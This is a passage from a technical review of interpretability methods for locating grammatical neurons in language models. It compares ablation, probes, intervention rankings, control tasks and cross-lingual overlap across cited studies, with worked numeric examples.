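An ablation tests one version of a model, and the neurons that matter may change during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows agreement neurons and attention heads through the training of Pythia models. Across ten training runs of Pythia 410M, each from a different random start, median accuracy on agreement was 96.9% by step 2,000, within the first 2% of training, and 91.7% at the end. The behaviour changed little after the early steps, but the paper describes behaviour and mechanism as decoupled, meaning that the two did not change together during training.

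Related evidence comes from the neurons with unusual distributions. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* applied the same intervention to the same 5% of neurons at several points in Pythia 1.4B's training. The intervention caused more grammatical errors as the neurons' distributions moved further from a bell curve, while the two control interventions showed little or no such trend. Neurons that matter little early in training can therefore become important later, so a result from one checkpoint may not hold at a later one.

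### A changed probability or a changed choice

An ablation's effect can also seem large or small depending on whether one measures the model's probabilities or its choices. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) took a method that other researchers had used to locate facts, such as the capital of Canada, in a few MLP neurons, and applied it to grammar. They asked BERT to fill in "this", "that", "these" or "those" before a noun. The method ranks neurons by integrated gradients and adjusts its threshold until two to five neurons remain.

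A search found the same hidden MLP neuron for every pair of a noun with "these" or "those". It found another neuron for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that". Neither neuron appeared for pairs of the opposite number. Setting the plural neuron to zero made all the tested plural modifiers less probable and most of the singular ones more probable. The effect extended to words not used in the search, such as "both", "several" and "various". Setting the singular neuron to zero had a similar but weaker effect in the opposite direction.

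Yet BERT rarely changed its choice between the right and the wrong determiner. On the main test, its accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%, and on three related tests it fell by 2.0 to 2.7 points. Probabilities can change a lot without changing the choice. Suppose BERT gives "those" a probability of 0.60 and "that" 0.02. If zeroing a neuron halves the first and doubles the second, the ratio falls from 30 to 7.5, but "those" is still much more likely.

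Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold "token expression patterns" and not knowledge, so editing them changes only which tokens a model tends to produce. They support this by showing that zeroing the plural neuron also made the word "scattered" less probable. "Scattered" can modify a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it occurs more often with plurals. The neuron's effect therefore reflects how often words occur together as well as the grammatical rule.

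They found similar limits with ROME, a method that edits a model's MLP weights. After they edited GPT-2 XL to continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is", the error didn't spread to sentences about "the pilots". If the edit had changed a general rule of agreement, it should have affected both subjects. Edits to facts also had narrow effects. A model edited to name Rome as the capital of Canada didn't answer Canada when the sentence began with Rome.

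The evidence from "scattered" and from ROME supports their conclusion better than the small number of changed choices does. If many neurons in BERT contribute to agreement, losing one would rarely reverse a choice, even if all of them followed the grammatical rule. In the LSTM, zeroing one unit did reduce accuracy to chance, but only on sentences where the short-range units carried the number of the wrong noun. A harder test for BERT would put a noun of the other number near the determiner, so that any backup based on nearby words would favor the wrong answer.

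## Do different methods pick the same neurons?

A researcher looking for past-tense neurons can rank them by difference of means, by the weights of a linear probe or by the greedy search of a Gaussian probe. If the top neurons were mostly the same in all three rankings, the choice of method would hardly matter. Antverg and Belinkov compared the three methods in multilingual BERT and in XLM-R, another multilingual model, using nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, gender and case. Not every language has every attribute, so there were 52 pairs of language and attribute. They tested each pair in layers 2, 7 and 12, which makes 156 combinations. For each combination, they ranked the layer's 768 residual-stream dimensions with each method. They call the rankings Linear, Gaussian and Probeless (the difference of means).

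### Swapping the probes

Researchers usually evaluate a ranking by training the probe that produced it, using only the top-ranked neurons. High accuracy could then mean that either the ranking or the probe is good. To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov trained both the linear and the Gaussian probe on neurons from every ranking. They did the same with each ranking reversed and with a random ranking.

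In almost half of the combinations, the normal rankings always beat the random order, which always beat the reversed rankings, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe, given enough neurons, was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its own best neurons. In other cases, the linear probe with a reversed ranking beat the Gaussian probe with its own best neurons, so someone who compared only these accuracies would conclude that the worst neurons were the best.

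The Gaussian probe does well partly because it memorises which words go with which label. This helps most with part of speech, since pronouns, determiners and similar words come from small, fixed sets. The probe does badly when few of the informative dimensions follow a bell curve, and its accuracy sometimes fell below that of always guessing the most common value. Neither effect depends on the quality of the ranking. Barez and colleagues add that a flexible enough probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even if the activations don't contain the information.

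A fair comparison of rankings has to use the same probe for each. With only a few neurons, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, but with more neurons its own ranking was better. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than both. All three generally did better than a random order, so they put informative neurons nearer the top.

### Changing the neurons instead

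Antverg and Belinkov then stopped using probes and changed the top-ranked neurons inside the model, to see how its word predictions changed. They did this in English, Spanish and French. To turn one value of an attribute, z, into another, z′, they shifted each chosen neuron's activation h:

h′ = h + α(q(z′) − q(z))

Here q(z) is the neuron's mean activation on words with value z. The coefficient α was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and decreased to 0 down the ranking.

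A good intervention should change only the attribute, so they counted predictions with the "correct lemma, wrong value". A lemma is the dictionary form of a word. If an intervention on tense changes "makes" to "made", the prediction counts because only the verb's tense has changed. "Make" doesn't count because it isn't past tense, and "prepared" doesn't count because it is a different verb.

For Spanish gender in layer 2 of multilingual BERT, shifting the 50 neurons ranked highest by Probeless made 49% of predictions wrong. The intended error, the right lemma with the wrong gender, occurred in 37% of all predictions, or about three quarters of the errors. Setting the same neurons to zero made only 1% of predictions wrong and never produced the intended error.

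Ablation was generally of little use for comparing the rankings, because in most combinations Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting the error rate. When errors appeared, the model often predicted common words such as "and" instead of another form of the same word.

Shifting the neurons produced clearer differences. The table shows the share of predictions with the correct lemma and wrong value in layer 12 of multilingual BERT, at the point where shifting more neurons stopped helping. The number of neurons shifted is in brackets.

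| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| French tense | 14% (150) | 7% (110) | 15% (90) |

Probeless did best in most cases and often needed fewer neurons, although it had usually been the weakest ranking in the probe tests. Gaussian, which had given the best small sets for probes, did worst. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model uses. Probeless had a less clear advantage in XLM-R, where Linear did about as well overall. For English tense in layer 7 of XLM-R, Linear reached 34% and Probeless only 9%. In three models trained on one language each, Probeless did best in most tests.

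However, the intervention may favour Probeless. For an attribute with two values, such as Spanish gender, Probeless scores a neuron by the gap between its mean activations for the two values. The intervention shifts each neuron in proportion to the same gap, so Probeless picks the neurons that the intervention will move furthest.

Suppose one neuron's mean activations for masculine and feminine words differ by 4, with a standard deviation of 8, while a second neuron's means differ by 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The second neuron separates the genders much better, but Probeless ranks the first higher. With α = 8, the test shifts the first neuron's activation by 32 and the second's by 8. A method that ranked the second neuron higher could therefore do worse in this test, even if the model relied more on that neuron.

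The same effect may help Linear beat Gaussian, because Linear's choices are usually closer to those of Probeless. The experiments are still good evidence that success with a probe doesn't guarantee a large effect on the model's output. But we can't tell from them how much of Probeless's advantage comes from choosing neurons that the model uses.

### How many neurons the lists share

Two random lists of 100 neurons out of 768 would share about 13 neurons on average:

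100 × 100/768 ≈ 13

Three random lists would have fewer than two neurons in common:

100 × (100/768)² ≈ 1.7

In every combination that Antverg and Belinkov tested, the top-100 lists from the three methods shared more neurons than this. The largest overlap was usually between Linear and Probeless. This makes sense because both look for neurons that separate the values of an attribute, while Gaussian selects neurons by how much they improve its probe.

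Antverg and Belinkov also compared lists for different languages. With Probeless, the top-100 lists for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70 neurons in layer 7 of multilingual BERT. With Gaussian, lists for different languages shared almost no neurons, which they suggest may be a weakness.

Another possible explanation is that the Gaussian search often skips near-copies of neurons it has already chosen. A tiny difference could lead it to choose one copy for Spanish and another for French, while Probeless would rank both highly in both languages. The Gaussian lists would then differ between the languages even if the model used the same neurons for grammatical number in each.

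### Grading methods by agreement

Nobody has a list of the correct neurons for a grammatical concept to grade these methods against. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) proposes grading each method by how well it agrees with the others, on the assumption that a neuron found by several methods is more likely to be informative.

The comparison covered Probeless, IoU, the Gaussian search and linear probes with L1, L2 or elastic net (combined L1 and L2) penalties. It tested BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, treating each part-of-speech, semantic and chunking tag as a separate concept. For each concept, it used every method's top 10, 30 and 50 neurons.

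Their first measure, AvgOverlap, is the average IoU between one method's list and each of the other lists, counting neurons instead of tokens.

Their second measure, NeuronVote, also uses the order of the neurons. To score a method, it gives each neuron points for its position on the other methods' lists, with the most points for first place and fewer for each place after it. The neurons with the most points form a consensus list, and the method's score is the IoU between its own list and the consensus list.

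For example, suppose three methods rank their top three neurons as 1, 2, 3; 2, 1, 4; and 2, 5, 1. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, the consensus list is neuron 2 with eight points, neuron 1 with six and neuron 5 with two. A fourth method that lists neurons 2, 5 and 6 shares two neurons with the consensus list, and the two lists contain four distinct neurons in total, so its NeuronVote is 2/4, or 0.50. Its AvgOverlap is 0.30, the mean of its overlaps with the three original lists (0.20, 0.20 and 0.50).

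The table shows average results for part of speech in BERT. The last column gives the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe trained on each method's top 30 neurons, if Fan and colleagues report it.

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 | 0.92 |
| Linear probe, elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 | – |
| Linear probe, L1 | 0.240 | 0.473 | 0.93 |
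| Linear probe, L2 | 0.177 | 0.362 | 0.95 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 | – |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.81 |

An AvgOverlap of 0.269 corresponds to two lists of 50 neurons sharing about 21. That is far above the three or so expected by chance, but more than half of each list is still unshared. Only the closest pairs of methods share over 60% of their top neurons, although the paper's summary gives that figure for the methods in general. In BERT's first layer, for instance, Probeless and the elastic-net probe overlapped by 66%. The probe with an L2 penalty overlapped by at most 29% with any other method.

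Grading methods by agreement and by probe accuracy can give opposite results. The L2 penalty had the best accuracy in the table but came near the bottom on agreement. Fan and colleagues suggest that the penalty selects groups of correlated neurons, which may repeat the same information. The L2 penalty agreed better with the other methods in the last layers of RoBERTa and XLM-R, where it came second to Probeless.

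The votes also aren't independent, because three of the six methods are the same linear probe with different penalties. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a "lobby" of similar methods could skew the results, but point out that Probeless came first without training a classifier. This is some evidence that similarity between methods doesn't fully determine the ranking. Still, three of the five methods used to score Probeless were linear probes, so any method that tends to agree with linear probes has an advantage. If the comparison had included three versions of the Gaussian search and one linear probe, Gaussian would probably have scored much better.

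### Agreement on the wrong neurons

Methods can also agree because they share a bias. All six methods in Fan and colleagues' comparison learn from the same labelled words. If most past-tense verbs in a corpus come from stories, a neuron that responds to storytelling could rank highly with every method.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, provide evidence that agreement between methods can mislead in current models, although they didn't study grammar. They ranked the rows of the weight matrices in attention and MLP layers, where each row produces one output number. Some of their methods estimate a row's effect on the model's predictions, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a prediction backwards through the layers. Simpler methods use only the size of a row's weights, its average activation, or a combination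 of weights and inputs called Wanda.

To test a ranking, they zeroed the 30% of rows that it placed last and measured perplexity. A good ranking should do little damage, because these rows are supposed to be the least important. They also checked how similar each ranking was when calculated from eight texts and from 128. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Correlation between rankings from 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity after zeroing the lowest 30% |
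|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients and LRP combined | 0.945 | 66 |

Wanda and average activation gave almost the same ranking every time, but removing the rows they placed last ruined the model. So a method can be very consistent and still wrong about which parts of the model matter.

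The simpler methods also agreed with each other. In the attention layers, their lists had an average IoU of about 0.72, compared with about 0.63 to 0.68 for the methods that estimate effects. Two lists that each picked 30% at random would have an IoU of about 0.18. A vote among the simpler methods would have made them look reliable. Eswar and colleagues think these methods agree because an obvious statistic, the size of the attention weights, drives all their rankings.

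*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) avoids the need for a vote by testing every method's neurons in the same way. It compares eight ways of scoring neurons by counting the prompts for which a group of neurons passes tests of both necessity and sufficiency. The baseline shuffles neurons between groups within each layer but keeps the groups the same size, so a method can't beat it merely by choosing large groups or the right layers.

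### Different neurons with the same effect

Two methods can also pick different neurons when both are right. Suppose a layer has 100 nearly identical neurons for plural number, and two methods each pick ten of them. If tiny differences decide which ten, the lists will share one neuron on average, for an IoU of about 0.05. Scoring the methods by their agreement would penalize both, although every neuron they picked tracks the concept.

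Eswar and colleagues found something similar when they looked for rows whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests. The top 1% of rows chosen by integrated gradients and by LRP had an IoU of only 0.03 to 0.06, compared with about 0.005 for LRP and a random list. Yet removing either set made the models refuse more often. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing LRP's rows for hateful requests raised the refusal rate from 0.49 to about 0.81. Removing the same number of random rows from each of those layers lowered it to 0.27 on average, so the increase depended on which rows were removed.

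A method can select similar neurons each time even when other neurons carry much of the same information. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, used L1 probes to select residual-stream dimensions that distinguish AI-written from human text. The dimensions selected from different samples of the data had an average IoU of 0.67 to 0.76, depending on which model had written the AI text. But fixing these dimensions at their means left the accuracy of a separate probe largely intact, so other dimensions must have carried much of the same information. Like the ablations of Dalvi and colleagues, this tested the effect on a probe, not on BERT's own predictions.

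Disagreement between methods can also show what one of them misses. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of finding MLP neurons that respond to a particular language. The older method uses how often a neuron's activation is positive in each language. The newer one compares the full distributions of activations, including negative values. In Llama 3.1 8B, both methods selected 989 of the same neurons, compared with about 30 expected by chance, but each also selected many that the other didn't.

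The researchers replaced the activations of each group with their average from other languages and measured the increase in the model's prediction loss on Wikipedia text:

| Neurons found by | Number | Increase in the target language | Increase in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 |
| Newer method only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 |
| Older method only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 |

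The neurons found by both methods were the most specific to their language, which supports Fan and colleagues' assumption. But keeping only those would exclude 1,983 others whose effects were also mostly limited to one language. The older method missed some of them because between 63% and 72% of the newer method's neurons for English had a negative average activation on English text.

The same paper has a control that would be useful for Antverg and Belinkov's intervention. The researchers shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations as the selected ones. This increased the loss in the target language by only 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons, so the size of the shift can't explain the effect.

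Combining methods can be useful even if their lists have almost nothing in common. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) used four methods to find hidden MLP neurons linked to emotions in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text. The IoU between the methods' lists was between 0 and 0.03. Zhou combined the rankings with a points system similar to NeuronVote and zeroed the top 256 neurons for fear. The model's accuracy on fear images fell by 12.9 percentage points (nine of 70 images), while its average accuracy on the other emotions and neutral images hardly changed. Zeroing matched control neurons had almost no effect. These results support the combined list, but Zhou didn't test the four original lists separately, so we can't tell whether combining them worked better than using just one.

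Low overlap between methods is easier to interpret if we know how much each method's selections change when it is repeated with new prompts. Wilam (2026, *Calibrated concept profiles*) measured this in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, using Python constructs such as loops as the concepts. Wilam generated two sets of prompts for each construct and selected the 5% of hidden MLP neurons that responded most strongly in each set. For "for" loops, the two lists shared 87% of their neurons, while random lists would share 5%. A different method would probably not share much more than 87% of its neurons with either list.

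Wilam's method measures each neuron's response relative to its usual variation at similar positions in the code. With broader categories of position, the lists shared a median of 73% to 87% of their neurons with the originals, depending on the categories. For 78 to 167 of the 169 constructs, this overlap was smaller than the overlap between the lists from the two sets of prompts. Changing how the method defines a neuron's normal behaviour can therefore affect which neurons it picks more than changing the prompts does.

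## Does a neuron track the grammatical concept or the words that carry it?

Even if every search method ranks the same neuron first for determiners (words such as "the", "a" and "those"), that neuron may respond only to "the". Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 tokens in the example corpus are determiners, and 600 of them are "the". A neuron that fires on every "the" and nothing else would have perfect precision, a recall of 0.60 and an IoU of 0.60, which is almost as high as neuron C's IoU for the past tense.

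A supposed past-tense neuron may likewise respond to the ending "-ed", or to the second word of a sentence, where English often has a verb. The table shows whether each of three neurons would fire on the italicized word.

| Sentence | Neuron for past tense | Neuron for "-ed" | Neuron for second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| They *walked* home | yes | yes | yes |
| They *went* home | yes | no | yes |
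| They have *walked* home | no | yes | no |
| After lunch they *went* home | yes | no | no |

A score on ordinary text averages over all of these cases, so all three neurons will score well if most of the text resembles the first row.

### Random labels for words

A probe adds a problem of its own because it can memorise which words take which labels, as the Gaussian probe did with part of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with a control task. They keep the text and the set of labels but give every distinct word a random label. "The" might become a verb and "dogs" an adverb wherever they occur. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its label. The score is then

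selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

These are the results for part-of-speech tags in the first layer of ELMo:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real labels and 21.6 points higher on the random ones, so its slight advantage on the real labels may come from memorizing words better.

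Selectivity also depends on the layer. In ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) than in the first but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present, which would help a probe with both kinds of label. So the layer where the probe is most accurate may not be the best place to look for part-of-speech neurons.

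*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to comparing probes by selectivity. Its own prompt-based probe was 94.28% accurate on real part-of-speech tags and 74.48% accurate on random ones. By selectivity it would be the worst probe in the comparison, but another experiment in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. This objection seems right, because a random label depends only on the word, which the activations usually identify.

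Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That conclusion would be too strong for a single neuron, because a neuron that responds to only one word can also have positive selectivity. Using the neuron that fires only on "the" to identify determiners gives the correct label for 96% of the example corpus. If each distinct word instead has a 10% chance of being labelled "determiner", the best threshold on this neuron is right about 91% of the time on average, little better than never firing. Its selectivity is therefore about 5 points, compared with about 10 for a neuron that fires on every determiner. Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorise, but not whether a neuron responds to a word or to its grammatical class.

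A similar control can test for the effect of position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes. The original probes did better in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B. One could likewise shuffle the labels "past" and "present" among verbs at the same position in their sentences. A neuron that responded only to position would score about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

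### New words and minimal pairs

Another remedy is to choose neurons using some words and test them on others. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) divides its data by lemma, so that no verb or noun in the test set appears in the training set in any form. A neuron that fires only on "the" would do well on a training set containing "the" but have a recall of zero on a test set containing only other determiners.

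Testing a neuron on held-out words doesn't rule out that it responds to word endings. A neuron that responds to "-ed" and does well on "walked" and "chased" will also do well on "jumped". A stricter test would choose past-tense neurons using regular verbs and test them on "went", "sang" and "bought", with participles, such as "walked" in "has walked", among the negative examples.

Words with more than one grammatical role also help test this. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes a probe that simply learns that "walk" is a verb. Such a probe would mislabel "walk" in "a long walk". A neuron that fires on "that" in "that dog" but not in "she said that it rained" must be using context, because the word is the same.

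Minimal pairs change one grammatical feature and keep nearly everything else constant. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used pairs such as "The parent near the cars" and "The parents near the cars", which call for "was" and "were". The subject is in the same position in both sentences, so position can't explain a difference in activation. At "parents", however, a neuron that responds to "-s" would look like a plural neuron. It is better to compare activations at the last word, "cars", because it is the same in both sentences and any difference there must come from the subject. Adding pairs such as "child" and "children" would test whether the neuron is only carrying forward the information that an earlier word ended in "-s".

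### The same neuron in another corpus

Even careful controls can fail if all the sentences come from one kind of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons, here meaning dimensions of BERT's final layer at the special token that represents the whole sentence. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

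Two people looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, but in 14% of the sets of random sentences. Both also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions, which mix all 768 dimensions. Across four corpora, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. Each corpus occupies its own region of activation space, and a linear classifier could tell the corpora apart. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the top ten sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. People also differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 1.6 patterns per set on average, and another found 0.56.

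Some relationships between neurons and words did hold across corpora. The team sorted each corpus into fifths by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each fifth. Within a single corpus, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with activation for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four corpora. That is still far more than expected by chance, but a stable relationship with a word such as "can" or "was" isn't evidence that a neuron tracks a grammatical concept.

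These results concern residual-stream dimensions and top sentences, so they don't show that every neuron score will fail on new text. Still, they are why a past-tense neuron found in novels also needs testing on news articles and manuals. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) makes a limited check of this kind for neurons that predict a particular next token. Each neuron's top prompts came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large collection of datasets. The match is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one dataset, but two parts is a small sample, and the paper leaves the neurons' weaker activations for future work.

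Labels for SAE features have similar problems. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found features that followed abstract concepts, such as expressions of regret and sadness, but also many whose activations and effects on the model's output didn't match their labels. A test with similarly spelled words would catch the mistake in the title, if spelling is the cause.

### Spanish and Russian plurals

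Spanish usually marks plural nouns with "-s" or "-es", while Russian often uses "-ы" or "-и". If one neuron tracks grammatical number in both languages, a shared ending can't explain why.

Stańczak and colleagues looked for shared neurons in 43 languages, using the last layer of multilingual BERT and of two sizes of XLM-R. For each language and attribute, their probe selected the 50 most informative neurons. On average, two languages shared about ten of these 50 (20%), while two random sets of 50 from BERT's 768 would share about three. The table shows how often the overlap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

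| Attribute | Language pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Mood | 105 | 0% | 7% | 5% |

The case for shared neurons is therefore much stronger for number than for tense or mood. Attributes with many possible values generally had less overlap, perhaps because their values don't correspond well between languages. Overlap was higher for languages with more training data.

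Closely related languages shared more neurons too, but they often share spellings as well as grammar. French and Spanish both use "-s" for many plurals, so an overlap between them is weaker evidence that neurons track the grammatical concept than an overlap between Spanish and Russian. Some dimensions may also help a probe with almost any attribute. They would then appear on the lists for number in both Spanish and Russian without being specific to number, and a comparison with random sets wouldn't reveal this. Comparing number in Spanish with, for example, tense in Russian would test for it.

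Brinkmann and colleagues compared different concepts in this way, using SAE features because changing individual neurons often affects unrelated concepts. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B and of Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model. For each concept in each of 23 languages, they trained a probe and found the 32 features that most influenced its predictions. The overlap between languages was as high as 50% for the same concept, while the overlap between different concepts averaged 13.9%. The two figures come from slightly different calculations, but such a large gap is hard to explain with features that are useful for every concept. The overlap between masculine gender and singular number was much higher than average, at 40.6%, probably because many languages mark both with the same ending or pronoun.

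Removing all the features that at least two languages shared reduced the probes' average accuracy in Llama to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter reduced it to 64%, so those features accounted for most of the drop. This experiment tested the probes rather than Llama's own output, so the team also changed single features while Llama translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the targeted property of the translation (tense, number or gender) and rarely affected the other two. However, it sometimes produced nonsense, and some features with a strong effect on the probe had little effect on the text.

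*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found that models that predict the next token use overlapping sets of neurons for agreement in different languages. Consistent with this, Gemma's agreement units for English and Russian also overlap.

### When neurons become shared

Riemenschneider and Frank traced how sharing develops during training, though for word senses rather than grammar. Before training, BLOOM-560M's best neurons for a concept were concentrated in the first layer. An untrained model hasn't learned any meanings, so these neurons can score well only because the sentences about a concept contain the same words. This makes an untrained model a useful baseline for grammatical neurons too. If its best neuron scores almost as well as the trained model's, the trained model's score probably reflects the spelling or frequency of words.

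By the end of training, two languages shared about a sixth of their top 500 neurons for a concept, or roughly 83. The model has around 100,000 MLP neurons, so two random lists of 500 would share two or three. Languages shared the most in layers 10 to 17 of 24. Those with the same script tended to share more, but Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which are related languages with different scripts, were also very similar.

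Riemenschneider and Frank then set the top 500 neurons for a concept to their typical values in Spanish sentences about it and had the model generate text. With the neurons for "earthquake" set this way, the model wrote about earthquakes in Spanish at training step 10,000. At step 400,000, it wrote mostly in English, for example a report of earthquakes in Japan. By then, the neurons influenced the subject of the text more than its language. The model never wrote in Swahili when the neurons were chosen from Swahili sentences, so the shared neurons seem biased towards languages with more training data.

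This is good evidence against an explanation based on Spanish spelling. But all the sentences were machine translations of the same English originals, so a neuron could still respond to a shared topic, or to names and numbers that stayed the same in translation. The study also didn't test whether tense or agreement neurons develop in the same way.

### Neurons for a single language

Other neurons respond to only one language. For each of six languages, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, ranked neurons by how well their average activation identified sentences in that language. They took the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest, to include neurons whose activation falls when the language appears. In the smallest version of XGLM, a multilingual model, any two languages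 shared only 21 to 93 of their 2,000 neurons. Most of these neurons were in the first and last few layers.

The team set a language's 2,000 neurons to their typical values for that language and had the models generate 100 texts. The average share of texts in the intended language rose from 9% to 88% in the smallest XGLM, but only from 15% to 36% in Llama 2 7B.

These results are compatible with the evidence for shared neurons. The search for French neurons counted Spanish sentences as negative examples, so a neuron that fired equally on both languages would score poorly in both searches, which partly explains the low overlap. Language-specific neurons also tend to be near the first and last layers of the model, while shared ones are nearer the middle.

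Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *From Neurons to Semantics*, found the same pattern in newer models, including Llama 3.1. They measured how often a sentence's MLP activations were closer to those of its translation than to those of any other sentence. The score was highest in the middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.84 for Italian and French, but 0.18 for Italian and Uighur. The test compares whole sentences, so meaning and topic could explain the matches without any shared neurons for grammar.

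A language-specific neuron can also look like a grammatical one in a mixed corpus. If half of the text is English and half French, a neuron that fires on every French noun will have perfect recall for "feminine noun" and reasonable precision, because no English noun has that label. Within the French text, though, it would do no better than chance at telling feminine nouns from masculine ones. Tests for a grammatical concept should therefore report a separate score for each language.

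### Phrase and sentence rhythms

Phrases and sentences are harder to separate from words because no single ending marks them. An, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*, borrowed a rhythm-based method from brain research. They joined many four-word English sentences, each made of two two-word phrases, into one long text. (In Chinese, they used four syllables.) They treated the text as if it arrived at four words per second and looked for hidden MLP neurons whose activations rose and fell once per second, in time with the sentences, or twice per second, in time with the phrases.

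If a neuron has activations a₁ to a₄ on the four words and repeats this pattern in every sentence, the strength of each rhythm is proportional to

sentence rhythm = √((a₁ − a₃)² + (a₂ − a₄)²)

phrase rhythm = |a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄|

Take sentences built like "Old dogs chase cats", and let a neuron's activation be 1 when it fires and 0 when it doesn't:

| Neuron fires on | Activations | Sentence rhythm | Phrase rhythm |
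|---|---|---|---|
| Both words of the first phrase | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Every noun | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Every verb | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

A neuron that responds only to a class of words, such as nouns, would look like a phrase neuron. Regular patterns of words can produce such rhythms, so An and colleagues also ran the models on sentences with their words in random order. They selected neurons whose rhythms were unusually strong in the original text compared with the shuffled text.

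But shuffling destroys both the phrases and the regular positions of nouns and verbs. A neuron that fires on every noun would also lose its rhythm, so it could still be mistaken for a phrase neuron. An and colleagues acknowledge that their control isolates the combined contribution of syntax and words. A better control would vary the word classes but keep the phrase boundaries, such as by adding sentences like "She left last week", where the verb comes second instead of third. A neuron that kept the same rhythm across both kinds of sentence would be more likely to follow phrases.

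All six models in the study had neurons that met the criteria. These neurons were most common in early layers in Gemma, middle layers in GPT-2 and later layers in Llama. In the layer where they were most common, they made up as much as 27% of the neurons in Gemma and 4.5% in Llama 3.1. Gemma's high share makes it more plausible that many of them respond to something simpler than phrase structure. In every model, layers with many sentence neurons also tended to have many phrase neurons. This may be because a neuron that responds to a single word class can produce both rhythms, as the verb neuron does.

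### Concepts that people find similar

Another way to check whether neurons respond to more than individual words is to compare them with people's judgements. *ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) used average precision to find expert neurons for concepts such as "cat" in Pythia models of several sizes. It measured the similarity of two concepts by how many expert neurons they shared, and compared this with similarities inferred from people's behaviour. The neuron-based similarities matched the human ones about as well as one person's judgements match another's, and better than similarities based on word or sentence embeddings did.

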